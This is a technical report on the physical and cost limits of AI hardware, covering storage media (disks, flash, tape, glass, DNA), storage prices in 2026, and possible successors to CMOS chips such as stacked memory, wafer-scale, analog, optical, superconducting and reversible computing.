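Light in ordinary fibre travels about 204,000 kilometres per second, or a metre in 5 nanoseconds. A signal from New York to London, 5,570 kilometres away, therefore needs at least 27 milliseconds. The fastest cable on that route, which opened in 2015, takes a little under 30. In hollow-core fibre, which carries light through air instead of glass, the minimum would be about 19 milliseconds, close to the limit set by the speed of light in a vacuum.

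Splitting one model across the Atlantic would therefore make it impractically slow. With Erdil's figures of 80 layers and four exchanges per layer, the crossings alone would take almost nine seconds per token. A second cable would double the bandwidth but would not reduce this delay.

Within a rack, the speed of light is a much weaker constraint. A signal crosses two metres of cable in about 10 nanoseconds, while Erdil assumes a delay of about a microsecond per hop, a hundred times longer. Switches, software and processors cause nearly all the delay. Engineers could shorten it a great deal, for example by using networks that need fewer hops, or by having the switches add up partial results on the way, as Ma and Patterson suggest.

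Reading from DRAM takes up to about 100 nanoseconds because it involves charging long wires and sensing the tiny charge in each cell. The speed of light isn't the obstacle, since light could travel 30 metres through air in that time. Gholami and colleagues note that memory latency has been even harder to reduce than bandwidth has been to increase.

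## Disks, flash and other storage

Disks, flash and tape keep their contents when the power goes off, unlike working memory such as HBM, so AI companies use them to store training data, saved models and archives. They cost much less per byte than working memory but are much slower.

### How a hard disk stores a bit

A hard disk contains a stack of spinning platters, each coated with a thin film of magnetic grains several nanometres across. To write a bit, a head just above the surface magnetises a small patch of grains in one of two directions. A sensor reads the bit by detecting the direction of the patch's magnetic field.

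Fitting more bits onto a platter requires shrinking the magnetic patch that stores each bit. Each patch needs several grains, because its edges follow the grains' outlines and are too ragged with only one or two. The grains must therefore shrink too, and heat can make small grains lose their magnetic state.

A grain keeps its direction because reversing it takes energy, in proportion to the grain's volume. The chance that thermal motion supplies that energy follows the same formula as for a transistor's energy barrier, *e*^(−*E*/*kT*). A grain typically has about a billion chances to flip each second, so with a barrier of 40 *kT* it keeps its direction for about seven years on average. A grain of half the volume has a barrier of 20 *kT* and keeps its direction for only half a second. This limit on how small a stable grain can be is called the superparamagnetic limit.

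Manufacturers can keep smaller grains stable by using a material that is harder to magnetise. But the head then needs a stronger field to write, and a tiny head can produce only a limited field.

### From fast growth to slow

IBM's first disk drive, in 1956, stored 2,000 bits per square inch, according to the Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit sq in*. The table shows areal density from 1956 onward, with later figures from Grochowski (2003), eWeek's *Video, Audio Storage Requirements to Boost Hard Drive Density* and Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026), in *Data Storage Trends*.

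| Period | Density at the end (gigabits per square inch) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1971 | 0.00078 | 50% |
| 1971–2003 | 70 | 43% |
| 2003–2011 | 744 | 34% |
| 2011–2025 | 2,130 | 8% |

Disk density was doubling every year around 2003. If it had kept growing at even 34% a year after 2011, disks would now be about 20 times denser.

Physicists had predicted roughly where the slowdown would come. The IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording* put the density limit set by heat near 1,000 gigabits per square inch for the usual method, which magnetises grains perpendicular to the platter. Density stayed at around 1,100 from 2016 to 2021, Tom's Hardware reported, although the largest drives grew from 10 to 20 terabytes. Manufacturers got much of that increase by fitting more platters into each drive.

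Earlier density limits had proved less firm. Frey and Sun note in *Magnetic nanoparticle information storage applications* that the projected maximum rose exponentially over time. In 2014, the industry's roadmap still forecast 10,000 gigabits per square inch and 100-terabyte drives by 2025, according to AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014). Drives reached about a fifth of the forecast density.

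### Heat-assisted recording

Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) allows drives to write on materials that are harder to magnetize. According to Heise's *Seagate Mozaic 4+*, a laser heats the spot to more than 400 °C just before the head writes, so a weaker field is enough. The spot then cools and holds its state firmly.

Seagate's HAMR drives now hold up to 44 terabytes, with more than 4 terabytes on each platter. Western Digital has shown a 40-terabyte HAMR drive and plans to mass-produce it from 2027, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 시대, HDD도 부족하다*.

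*Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) says that Seagate began shipping HAMR drives in quantity in early 2025, after more than 25 years of work and 14 years after a laboratory demonstration. This supports the view that hardware progresses slowly, since most of the delay came after researchers knew the method worked.

Seagate expects to ship 50-terabyte drives to customers for testing in late 2027, TweakTown reports. The company's roadmap in *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (Trantham, 2026) continues to more than 80 terabytes by about 2033. Going from 44 to 80 terabytes in seven years would mean growth of only 9% a year, so even Seagate isn't promising a return to the faster growth of earlier decades.

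Trantham lists several obstacles. Smaller grains are less strongly magnetic and vary more in the temperature at which they lose their magnetism, so the laser doesn't affect them all equally. The head must also fly closer to the platter, and the sensor becomes noisier as it shrinks. To reach 10 terabytes per platter, Seagate is studying grains arranged in a regular pattern and spots that can hold more than two magnetic states.

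### Flash

A flash cell is a transistor with a layer that traps electrons. The trapped charge changes the voltage that turns the transistor on, and the chip reads the cell by measuring that voltage. To store more bits in a cell, the chip has to distinguish more levels of charge within the same range.

| Bits per cell | Levels | Capacity gained over the previous row | Gap between levels (one-bit cell = 100%) |
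|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 33% |
| 3 | 8 | 50% | 14% |
| 4 | 16 | 33% | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 25% | 3% |

Each extra bit stored in a flash cell adds proportionally less capacity and makes errors more likely. Writing and erasing push electrons through a thin insulator, which slowly damages it and lets charge leak out. A small leak that is harmless in a one-bit cell can change the value stored in a four-bit cell. Cells with more bits therefore survive fewer rewrites and need more error correction. They are also slower to write, because the chip has to add charge in small steps and check the level after each one.

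The other way to increase density is to stack cells. Kioxia and SanDisk presented flash with 332 layers in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fujifilm plans 5x production boost of 100TB magnetic storage tapes*. A factory deposits the layers one at a time, then etches narrow holes through the whole stack. Every layer adds time and materials, and deeper holes are harder to keep straight, so doubling the layers doesn't halve the cost per bit.

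Lauhoff and Shahidi found that flash density grew by 31% a year from 2012 to 2025, to about 18,600 gigabits per square inch, nearly nine times the density of a disk. But if the densest chips have about 300 layers, each layer holds 62 gigabits per square inch, far less than a disk's surface. For density to grow 31% a year for another decade through stacking alone, chips would need about 5,000 layers. According to DSHR's Blog, both stacking layers and adding bits per cell are likely to run into limits.

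### Tape

Tape has more demonstrated room to improve. The current generation, LTO-10, stores only about 20 gigabits per square inch, but a cartridge holds up to 40 terabytes because it contains more than a kilometre of tape. In 2020, IBM and Fujifilm demonstrated 317 gigabits per square inch, enough for a 580-terabyte cartridge, according to Tom's Hardware's *LTO roadmap extends to 365 TB per cartridge*.

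The companies behind the format have nevertheless slowed their roadmap to put reliability, cost and manageable backup times ahead of capacity, so how fast tape improves in the next few years will depend little on its physical limit.

### Prices in 2026

From 2012 to 2025, the price per terabyte fell by about 17% a year for flash, 13% for disks and 14% for tape. In 2026, the price per terabyte rose steeply. The table's prices for 30-terabyte drives come from Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* (SSDs, or solid-state drives, store data in flash). Its tape prices, which are for uncompressed data, come from TechRadar's *Tape storage is not dead yet* and *40TB LTO-10 tapes quietly go on sale for $494*.

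| Medium | Mid-2025 ($ per terabyte) | August–September 2026 ($ per terabyte) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash (SSD for data centres) | 115 | 753 | 6.5 times |
| Hard disk | 16.50 | 40.50 | 2.5 times |
| Tape (LTO-10 cartridge) | 9–10.50 | 12.35 | 1.2–1.3 times |

The drive prices come from an index by VDURA, which sells systems that combine flash with disks and so benefits if flash looks expensive. VDURA has revised its past figures upwards once. Other evidence points the same way but suggests a smaller rise for flash. Contract prices for 256-gigabyte consumer SSDs roughly quadrupled in a year, from $33.30 to $134.20, according to *SSD на 256 ГБ за год подорожал в 4 раза* (2026). Hard-disk prices roughly doubled, according to SlashGear's *When Could SSD And HDD Prices Finally Come Down?*

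At the earlier rates of decline, a fourfold to 6.5-fold rise in flash prices cancels seven to ten years of progress, and the rise in disk prices cancels about six. Prices rose because AI companies bought more than factories could supply, not because the technology got worse. Flash makers also moved capacity to DRAM and HBM, as UDN's *集邦：第3季全球前五大NAND品牌營收季增25.2%* reports. Some of the rise may soon reverse. TechRadar's *NAND prices could finally be set to fall* reports that the spot price of flash fell about 20% in a few weeks in late 2026, although contract prices were still rising.

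### Glass and DNA

Microsoft's *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage* describes a complete system that writes data into glass with very short laser pulses. A plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick holds 4.8 terabytes in 301 layers. One laser beam writes 25.6 million bits per second, so filling the plate takes 17 days. An LTO-10 drive writes about 140 times as fast.

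The density is far from a physical limit. Each bit occupies the volume of a glass cube about 860 nanometres wide, which contains some 40 billion atoms. Energy isn't the obstacle either, since the reported 10.1 nanojoules per bit adds up to about a tenth of a kilowatt-hour for the whole plate.

More beams would make writing faster. According to Microsoft's *Project Silica* (2026), bench tests support writing many closely spaced spots at once, and the route to a product is "gated only by the laser". The project has also moved to a cheaper glass, which simplifies the equipment but cuts the capacity to 2 terabytes. Tom's Hardware doubts that Microsoft is close to selling the technology, partly because it hasn't settled on a writing method. Optica's *High-Speed Laser Writing Method Could Pack 500 Terabytes of Data* (2021) projected a far higher capacity for a CD-sized disc.

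DNA could store far more in the same space. It has four kinds of base, so each base can encode two bits. A gram of single-stranded DNA contains about 1.8 × 10²¹ bases, enough to store about 450 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Lauhoff and Shahidi estimate that the industry shipped about 1,645 exabytes of hard-disk capacity in 2025. Less than four grams of DNA could hold that much data, though real systems would require more DNA for spare copies and error correction.

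Actual demonstrations of DNA storage are tiny by comparison. In 2026 the Library of Congress prepared a one-gigabyte DNA vial for a time capsule, according to Artdaily's *Library to add cutting-edge molecular data storage device* (2026). A terabyte takes at least four trillion bases. To match an LTO-10 drive and cartridge, a machine would have to write about 1.8 billion bases per second at three trillionths of a dollar per base. Lauhoff and Shahidi call DNA storage slow and expensive and expect no viable alternative to disk, flash and tape within ten years.

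### What an AI system needs

A very large model with ten trillion parameters (weights) of two bytes each takes up 20 terabytes. A training set of 100 trillion tokens, at about four bytes per token, takes up about 400 terabytes. A rack with 500 of the 44-terabyte disks holds 22,000 terabytes. If each disk reads 270 megabytes per second, in the middle of TechRadar's range for data-centre disks, the rack reads 135 gigabytes per second.

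| Data | Size (terabytes) | Share of the rack | Time to read at the rack's full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 20 | 0.1% | 2.5 minutes |
| Training set | 400 | 1.8% | 49 minutes |
| Everything on the rack | 22,000 | 100% | 45 hours |

Storage capacity isn't a constraint. Saving a new version of the model every day for a year would fill a third of the rack. At August 2026 prices, the rack's disks would cost about $900,000, compared with nearly $10 billion for the hardware in the second phase of xAI's Colossus.

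Reading the training set isn't a constraint either. A training run that reads it once over three months needs 51 megabytes per second, which a single disk could supply. A video collection a thousand times larger would need about $16 million of disks in 18 racks, still a small part of the cost of a large cluster.

Speed matters more when a system has to wait for the data. During training, developers regularly save the model and the training program's intermediate values so they can restart after a fault. At about 14 bytes per parameter, each copy takes up 140 terabytes, and the disk rack would need 17 minutes to write it. Developers can avoid much of the wait by using flash, or by copying the data to working memory first and writing it out while training continues.

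Running AI agents makes read speed more important. UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢* covers a September 2026 forecast in which TrendForce says demand for data-centre SSDs has shifted from training towards retrieving and caching data for AI in use. Llama 3, for example, needs a 43-gigabyte cache for a text of 128,000 tokens. One hard disk would take almost three minutes to read the cache back, while an SSD reading 10 gigabytes per second would take about four seconds. Recomputing it on an H200 would take at least nine seconds, so storing the cache saves time on flash but not on a single disk.

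Disks are likely to fall further behind here. Their read speed depends mainly on how closely bits sit along a track, while their capacity also depends on how closely the tracks sit together. By Trantham's figures, a 300-fold rise in density makes bits only eight times shorter along the track. Denser disks therefore take longer to read in full.

Companies can read data faster by spreading it over many drives, if they can afford them. But a rack of 500 disks still delivers data 36 times more slowly than the memory of a single H200. An AI that generates text has to keep its weights in working memory however cheap or dense disks become, so better storage would do little to speed it up.

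## Technologies that could succeed today's chips

Rubin's successors could become about 130 times more efficient at 16-bit arithmetic before they reach the estimated limit of CMOS. Going further would take a different kind of computer. Some candidates extend silicon chips by stacking them, enlarging them or changing the material of the transistors. Others compute with analog currents, light, superconductors or random noise, or recover the energy that ordinary switches waste.

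### Stacking memory and logic

An ordinary processor has one layer of transistors, and its memory sits beside it. Stacking puts the memory directly above the circuits that use it. This shortens the wires, which saves energy, and makes room for many more of them, because they can rise from the whole surface of the processor instead of leaving along its edges. Stacking therefore improves memory bandwidth more than arithmetic performance.

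Chipmakers already bond finished chips on top of each other. HBM is made this way, and AMD has sold processors with extra cache bonded to them since 2022. The next step would be to put HBM on top of an AI processor, and the main obstacle is heat. When the Belgian research centre imec simulated this design, the GPU's hottest point reached 141.7 °C, compared with 69.1 °C for the usual side-by-side layout with the same cooling, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM on GPU architectures*. A combination of changes brought the peak down to 70.8 °C. Halving the GPU's clock speed, one of the changes imec examined, slowed AI training by 28%, as TechRadar's *HBM-on-GPU set to power the next revolution in AI accelerators* reports.

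*Beyond HBM-on-GPU* (Chen, Lofrano and colleagues, 2026) simulates another imec design, in which the memory chips stand on their sides like books on a shelf. Plates of silicon, copper or diamond between them carry the heat upwards. With silicon plates, the peak temperature was 103.4 °C, compared with 121.7 °C in a flat stack of the same memory capacity. Making the stack taller or putting more memory chips between the plates increases capacity but also raises the temperature. The table shows three arrangements with copper plates, all 5 millimetres tall.

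| Memory chips between plates | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Peak temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 337 | 58.8 | 100.2 |
| Two | 506 | 88.2 | 112.7 |
| Two thinner ones (so more fit in total) | 674 | 117.6 | 118.7 |

These designs would have 2.7 to 5.3 times Rubin's memory bandwidth. But DRAM loses its charge faster when hot, and manufacturers usually rate it for no more than 85 to 105 °C. Diamond plates would cool the first arrangement to 86.9 °C, but the researchers don't estimate their cost.

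Chen and his co-authors also simulated the training of a 32-billion-parameter model. The stacked memory made training faster at first, but adding more bandwidth after that barely helped, because arithmetic had become the bottleneck. Decode would probably benefit more, since its speed is limited mostly by memory, but Chen's team did not simulate it.

A more ambitious method, monolithic 3D, builds each layer of transistors directly on the one below, which allows much finer vertical wires than those between bonded chips. Making silicon transistors normally takes temperatures well above 400 °C, which would damage the finished layers underneath, so the upper layers need other materials.

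In December 2025, a group of American universities presented a monolithic chip with carbon nanotube transistors and resistive memory (which stores a bit as high or low electrical resistance) on top of ordinary silicon. Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025) reports that it has four times the read bandwidth and computing throughput of a flat design with the same area and delay. Penn Engineering's *Scientists and U.S. Foundry Achieve 3D Chip Breakthrough to Accelerate AI* (2025) emphasizes that SkyWater, a commercial factory, made it.

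SkyWater used a 90- to 130-nanometre process, about two decades behind the leading edge, and the flat design used for comparison was equally old. Progress has also been slow. Max Shulaker of MIT held up an earlier wafer of this kind at a US government technology summit in 2019, according to IEEE Spectrum, and full circuits of memory and logic took another six years. For nanotubes to compete with modern silicon, engineers still need low-resistance contacts, thinner insulating layers and a reliable way to add the impurities that set a transistor's behaviour, according to *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025).

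Indium oxide is another option, because manufacturers can deposit it at about 225 °C. *200 mm Wafer-Scale Monolithic 3D Integration of Atomic Layer-Deposited Oxide Semiconductors* (Niu, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a single wafer with more than 100,000 devices in three layers, where adding the upper layers didn't harm the lower ones. The transistors still vary a good deal, and in the middle layer the threshold voltage had a standard deviation of 0.11 volts. At the leakage rate measured in the paper, a transistor with a threshold voltage one standard deviation below average leaks about eight times as much as an average one.

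Niu and his co-authors also designed a four-layer AI accelerator. In simulation, it ran 1.4 to 2.9 times as fast as a flat version. Both versions used oxide transistors, so the comparison doesn't show an advantage over silicon. The logic also uses only one of the two transistor types that CMOS pairs, so many gates draw current even when nothing is switching.

### Wafer-sized chips

Chipmakers normally cut a wafer into dozens of processors, which data centres then reconnect with cables. The American company Cerebras leaves the wafer whole. Its WSE-3, released in 2024, is a square of silicon about 21.5 centimetres wide with 900,000 small cores, each next to its own piece of SRAM. Every wafer has some defects, so the design includes spare cores and routes data around the faulty ones.

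Making a single chip from a whole wafer relieves the limits on memory bandwidth and on links between chips. Cerebras says its WSE-3 has a total memory bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second, about 950 times that of Nvidia's Rubin. In *Breaking the Molecular Dynamics Timescale Barrier Using a Wafer-Scale System* (2024), Santos and colleagues, from Cerebras and several US national laboratories, used the earlier WSE-2 to simulate atoms in a metal, with one core for each atom. It completed 179 times as many steps per second as Frontier, then one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Extra GPUs could not make up the difference because the steps had to run one after another, as they do when a language model writes text.

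The main drawback is memory capacity. The WSE-3 holds 44 gigabytes in SRAM, so a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters needs two wafers and a model with a trillion needs 23. It will be hard to fit much more on later versions, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. A wafer-sized chip also saves only the energy of sending data between chips. Its transistors are made with TSMC's 5-nanometre process and take as much energy to switch as those in any other chip made that way.

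Wafer-sized chips are nevertheless sold commercially. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, which makes them, mainly to make its models respond faster.

### Atom-thin transistors

When a transistor's gate gets very short, it loses control of the current in the channel beneath it, and the transistor leaks. A thinner channel helps because all of it is close to the gate. But silicon conducts poorly when it is only a few atoms thick, because electrons scatter off its rough surfaces. A sheet of molybdenum disulphide is naturally smooth and three atoms thick, so transistors made from it could in principle be shorter than silicon ones without leaking more.

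Two groups built simple processors from atom-thin semiconductors in 2025. Ao and colleagues at Fudan University described theirs, which has about 5,900 transistors and ran at 1,000 cycles per second, in *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor based on two-dimensional semiconductors*. Ghosh and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University combined two atom-thin materials to make complementary types of transistor, and their computer reached 25,000 cycles per second. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock speed about 70,000 times that of the Pennsylvania State computer.

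Manufacturers still have to grow atom-thin sheets evenly over large wafers and attach metal contacts with low resistance. Even if they succeed, transistors made from these sheets will still be CMOS switches, and their voltage can't fall much further than silicon's. The material could help chips approach the CMOS limit, but probably not pass it.

### Analog computing inside memory

Fetching a number from memory takes far more energy than multiplying it, so one way to save energy is to multiply numbers where they are stored. In an analog memory array, each cell stores a parameter as an electrical conductance. Applying a voltage to a row sends a current through each cell equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents in each column add up on a shared wire. An array with *N* rows and *N* columns therefore does *N*² multiplications at once without moving any parameters.

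The inputs and results are still digital, so the chip has to convert them. Each row needs one input conversion, each column needs one output conversion, and the array performs 2*N*² operations, counting additions. The conversion energy is therefore

energy per operation = (input conversion + output conversion) ÷ 2*N*.

If the two conversions together take a picojoule, an array with 256 rows uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation on them, about a fiftieth of the energy Rubin uses for an 8-bit operation. With 16 rows, conversion alone would take almost a third as much energy as Rubin uses. Large arrays are therefore essential, but they accumulate more noise, and a converter uses more energy with each extra bit of precision.

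In 2023, Le Gallo and colleagues at IBM described one of the best-documented chips in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory for deep neural network inference*. They measured 9.8 × 10¹² operations per joule with 8-bit inputs and outputs, in the chip's fastest but less accurate mode. That was more than three times the H100's efficiency at 8 bits, though Rubin has since matched it. IBM used a 14-nanometre process, so a version made with a newer process might be more efficient. The chip held only about four million parameters, so a 70-billion-parameter model would need almost 17,000 chips.

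Splitting Infinity's sceptical essay *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that small changes in temperature, manufacturing or interference distort every analog signal, and that most analog computing companies have failed or switched to digital logic for this reason. But in 2025 a team at Peking University reported solving matrix equations to 24-bit precision by repeatedly correcting a rough analog answer. The matrices were only 16 numbers wide, and each correction takes extra time and energy.

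Unlike earlier neural networks, a language model has to store a cache that changes with every token, as well as parameters that stay fixed while it runs. This is a problem because rewriting the memory cells in IBM's chip is slow and wears them out. Niu's design uses a second type of cell for the changing data. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux et al., 2025) proposes a similar solution and estimates that it could cut the energy used for attention, the computation that reads the cache, by a factor of up to 10,000 compared with a GPU. The estimate comes from simulation and leaves out the rest of the model.

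Splitting Infinity presents digital computing in memory, which puts small arithmetic circuits beside the memory cells, as more promising. This would also shorten the wires, without the problems of analog signals.

### Optical computing

An optical processor encodes numbers in the brightness or phase of light. A modulator multiplies by letting through a fraction of the light, and a detector adds by collecting several beams. Light doesn't have to charge wires, and charging wires accounts for about half of the energy used at the CMOS limit. Beams of different colours can also pass through the same components at once.

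*Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed et al., 2025) describes a complete optical processor from the American company Lightmatter. The processor ran standard neural networks for recognising images, processing text and playing Atari games almost as accurately as ordinary digital hardware. It performed 65.5 × 10¹² operations per second in a 16-bit format while using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That is about 0.8 × 10¹² operations per joule, a little over a third of Rubin's efficiency at 16 bits.

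Only 2% of that power went into the light. The rest went into the electronics, which turn each digital number into a voltage and then into light, measure the result, convert it back to a digital number and store it. Making the optical part perfect would therefore hardly change the total power. As with analog memory, larger arrays would spread the energy used for conversion over more operations.

Optical components also must be about as large as the wavelength of the light they carry, which Splitting Infinity puts at 10 to 100 times the size of a transistor. The essay notes that optical computing companies have turned to optical links for data centres instead, and Lightmatter now sells such links. Splitting Infinity still considers light the most promising alternative to CMOS, because one component can carry many signals.

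### Superconducting logic

Some metals become superconductors when they are cold enough, which means they lose all electrical resistance. Superconducting logic uses Josephson junctions, thin barriers between two superconductors. A junction switches when the current through it passes a threshold. Switching takes very little energy, and the wires don't heat up as they carry signals. In principle, superconducting logic reduces both terms in the CMOS energy model.

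Ayala and colleagues (2021) at Yokohama National University built a 4-bit processor called MANA from more than 20,000 junctions. They put the energy of each switching at 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, about half the Landauer limit at room temperature. (The processor runs at 4.2 kelvin, where the Landauer limit is 70 times lower, so it doesn't break any law of physics.)

Refrigeration greatly increases the energy this logic needs. A perfect refrigerator would use about 70 joules to remove a joule of heat at that temperature, and real ones use several hundred to a thousand. At a thousand, each switching takes 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules from the power grid. That is about 35 times less than the H100 uses per transistor switching, and Ayala and his co-authors estimated an 80-fold advantage over a 7-nanometre chip. But in Ho's model of CMOS at its limit, switching a transistor and charging its share of the wires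 takes about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, a quarter of what the superconducting logic needs. The comparison is rough because a junction and a transistor don't do exactly the same work, but it suggests that this kind of superconducting logic could use less energy than today's chips, though not less than the best possible CMOS.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. Josephson junctions are much larger than transistors, and nobody has made a dense superconducting memory that could hold a modern AI model. Keeping the model in ordinary memory outside the refrigerator would require a great many cables, each letting in heat. MANA is also far from a full-speed computer, since its designers tested the whole processor at low speed and only parts of it at 2.5 gigahertz.

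### Thermodynamic computing

Thermodynamic computers use the random thermal motion that digital switches have to resist. Many AI methods need random samples, such as a varied set of plausible images. A digital chip has to calculate its random numbers, but a noisy circuit can produce them directly.

Some thermodynamic computers can also invert matrices. Noise makes the voltages in a network of coupled electrical circuits fluctuate, and the way two voltages vary together depends on all the couplings. If the couplings represent a matrix, measuring these joint variations gives its inverse. Melanson and colleagues (2025), from the company Normal Computing, demonstrated this with eight coupled circuits on a circuit board in *Thermodynamic computing system for AI applications*.

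The largest claims are based on simulations. In October 2025 another company, Extropic, estimated that hardware based on its design could generate simple images using about one ten-thousandth of the energy a GPU uses. It had made small test circuits but not a chip that could run the whole task. The images were tiny pictures of clothing that ordinary computers generate easily, and nobody has shown that the method works for a large language model. Connecting every circuit to every other also gets harder as the network grows, because doubling the circuits roughly quadruples the connections.

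### Reversible computing

CMOS chips waste energy because they charge and discharge their wires abruptly. When a gate's output rises, the full supply voltage *V* pushes charge through the transistor, which loses ½*CV*² as heat, where *C* is the capacitance. When the output falls, the chip discharges the wire and loses another ½*CV*² as heat. Switching more slowly doesn't help while the supply voltage stays constant.

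In adiabatic charging, the supply voltage itself rises gradually, so there is never much difference in voltage across the transistor. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the loss as

*E* = (*RC*/*T*) × *CV*²,

where *R* is the transistor's resistance and *T* is the time the voltage takes to rise. If *T* is 20 times *RC*, the loss is a tenth of ½*CV*², and if *T* is 200 times *RC*, it is a hundredth. As the voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the power supply, which can reuse it.

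Real circuits also leak, and the leakage lasts longer when they run more slowly. Thornton adds a fixed loss and a leakage term:

*E* = (*RC*/*T*) × *CV*² + fixed loss + leakage power × *T*.

The best speed is therefore the one at which the first and last terms are equal. Slowing the chip further adds more leakage loss than gentler switching saves. Cutting leakage to a quarter would halve both the best speed and the combined loss from leakage and switching.

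To recover its charge, the circuit must also avoid erasing information. IEEE's *Reversible Computing* defines a computation as reversible if each output could have come from only one input, which rules out ordinary AND gates. Thornton explains that when an adiabatic circuit erases a bit, it has no path for returning that bit's charge, so it loses the full switching energy, which is far more than the Landauer limit. A reversible computer therefore keeps its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs the steps backwards to clear its memory. This requires extra circuits and steps.

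#### Buying efficiency with more chips

Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the British company Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy fourfold. More exactly, it cuts power fourfold, because each operation takes half the energy and the chip does half as many operations per second. Two chips at half speed then do the work of one at full speed using half the electricity.

At recent prices this costs more than it saves, as does running chips at a very low voltage. A second H100 would cost about $30,000 and save about $1,500 of electricity over five years. Even if chips cost a tenth as much, the second one would cost twice what it saved. Slower chips give off less heat, so engineers could pack them more closely, but a company would still have to pay for the silicon. A company that can't get more electricity at any price might accept the extra cost.

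The trade also works only for tasks that many chips can share. Thornton thinks adiabatic circuits are unlikely to work as general-purpose processors and suggests using them for repetitive arithmetic while ordinary logic handles control.

#### The first test chips

Vaire's test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles the charge. In August 2025 it used about 30% less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a second-hand account, says that a conventional adder would have used 1.41 times as much energy, which is a similar saving of 29%. It also gives a factor of 1.77 for a plain array of capacitors, and a speed of 500 megahertz.

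These are modest savings for simple circuits. eeNews Europe quotes Earley as saying that Vaire kept the logic "relatively simple and unoptimized" so its engineers could focus on the power supply. In May 2025 the company said that its components could halve the electricity used by many computations, but Kahn (2025) noted that nobody had independently verified this. Vaire also says it has a "deep belief" that all computation will be reversible in 15 years, but a 30% saving on an adder is very little evidence for that.

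A slower chip from the University of Edinburgh saved more energy. Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, built a network of 16 artificial neurons that sorts 64-pixel images of arrows by direction. It was right more than 95% of the time, and a simulated equivalent without energy recovery used 2.1 to 6.8 times as much energy. The chip ran at one megahertz, and it can't run any other network because its connections are fixed in the hardware.

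In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) counts about a dozen earlier research programmes that made adiabatic chips. Many of the chips worked, but none led to a product. He mainly blames the inductors, the coils that store the recovered energy between cycles, because they lose too much of it. A reversible chip moves about as much energy in each cycle as the chip it replaces, so the coils have to handle nearly all of that power.

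He proposes a superconducting inductor that stores more energy in less space. By his calculation, a single layer of these inductors could supply a small chip that controls a quantum computer, but a high-end AI processor would need hundreds of layers. The inductors would also have to be kept cold, so the system would again need energy for refrigeration. DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, though it still faced a challenge.

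### Quantum computers

A quantum computer can hold a combination of many states at once, but measuring it yields only one of them. It is faster than an ordinary computer only when a programmer can make the wrong answers cancel out, and people know how to do this for a limited set of problems. The gains are enormous for factoring large numbers and simulating some molecules. Searching an unsorted list of a trillion items would take about a million steps instead of a trillion, so a quantum computer whose steps were a million times slower would gain nothing. Nobody knows how to make the matrix arithmetic of large language models much faster with a quantum computer, partly because loading billions of parameters into a quantum state would take a long time.

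### The case against a successor

Splitting Infinity predicts that none of these technologies will displace CMOS in general use in the foreseeable future. The essay calls a successor a "trillion dollar bill that nobody has picked up", despite decades of attempts. It predicts that computers will keep improving for perhaps 30 years and then stop, though its writer is unsure. Most of the evidence fits this view, since the alternatives tend to have larger components, need very low temperatures or lose their advantage when they exchange data with digital electronics.

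The computer scientist Michael Frank, who moved from Sandia National Laboratories to Vaire, argues the opposite. His *Reversible Computing* (2021) calls reversible machines the only future for general digital computing, because thermodynamics sets hard limits on all others. Sandia's *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) cites an industry projection that the energy of a typical logic signal will stop falling around 2030, at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. Ho's midpoint for the energy needed to switch a transistor at the CMOS limit is less than a thousandth of that. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a signal charges wires and several transistors, but the industry clearly doesn't expect to approach the CMOS limit soon.

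Frank's argument explains why a successor to today's chips would be valuable, but it doesn't show that one will work. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Earley proved in 2022 that even a reversible computer must give off some heat. Practical losses from leakage and imperfect coils are likely to limit efficiency long before this unavoidable heat does.

Past failures to replace silicon are weaker evidence against new alternatives than they seem, however, because earlier alternatives had to compete with silicon that was improving very quickly. Suppose a new technology is ten times as efficient as today's chips but takes ten years to reach the market. If silicon's efficiency improves by 34% a year, it will be 19 times better by then, and the new technology will be only about half as efficient as silicon. At 12% a year, the recent rate for 16-bit arithmetic, silicon will be only three times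 better, and the new technology will still be about three times as efficient. Slower progress in silicon therefore makes a replacement more worthwhile to develop, although it doesn't make the engineering easier.

### Ranking the candidates

The order below reflects how close each technology has come, in measurements of real hardware, to a useful advantage over current AI processors.

| Rank | Technology | Best evidence | Main obstacle |
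|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stacked memory and logic | Already on sale as HBM and stacked cache | Heat, when the memory sits on a powerful processor |
| 2 | Wafer-sized chips | Already on sale; 179 times Frontier's speed in one simulation | Little memory per wafer |
| 3 | Analog computing in memory | Test chip about as efficient as Rubin at 8 bits | Precision and capacity |
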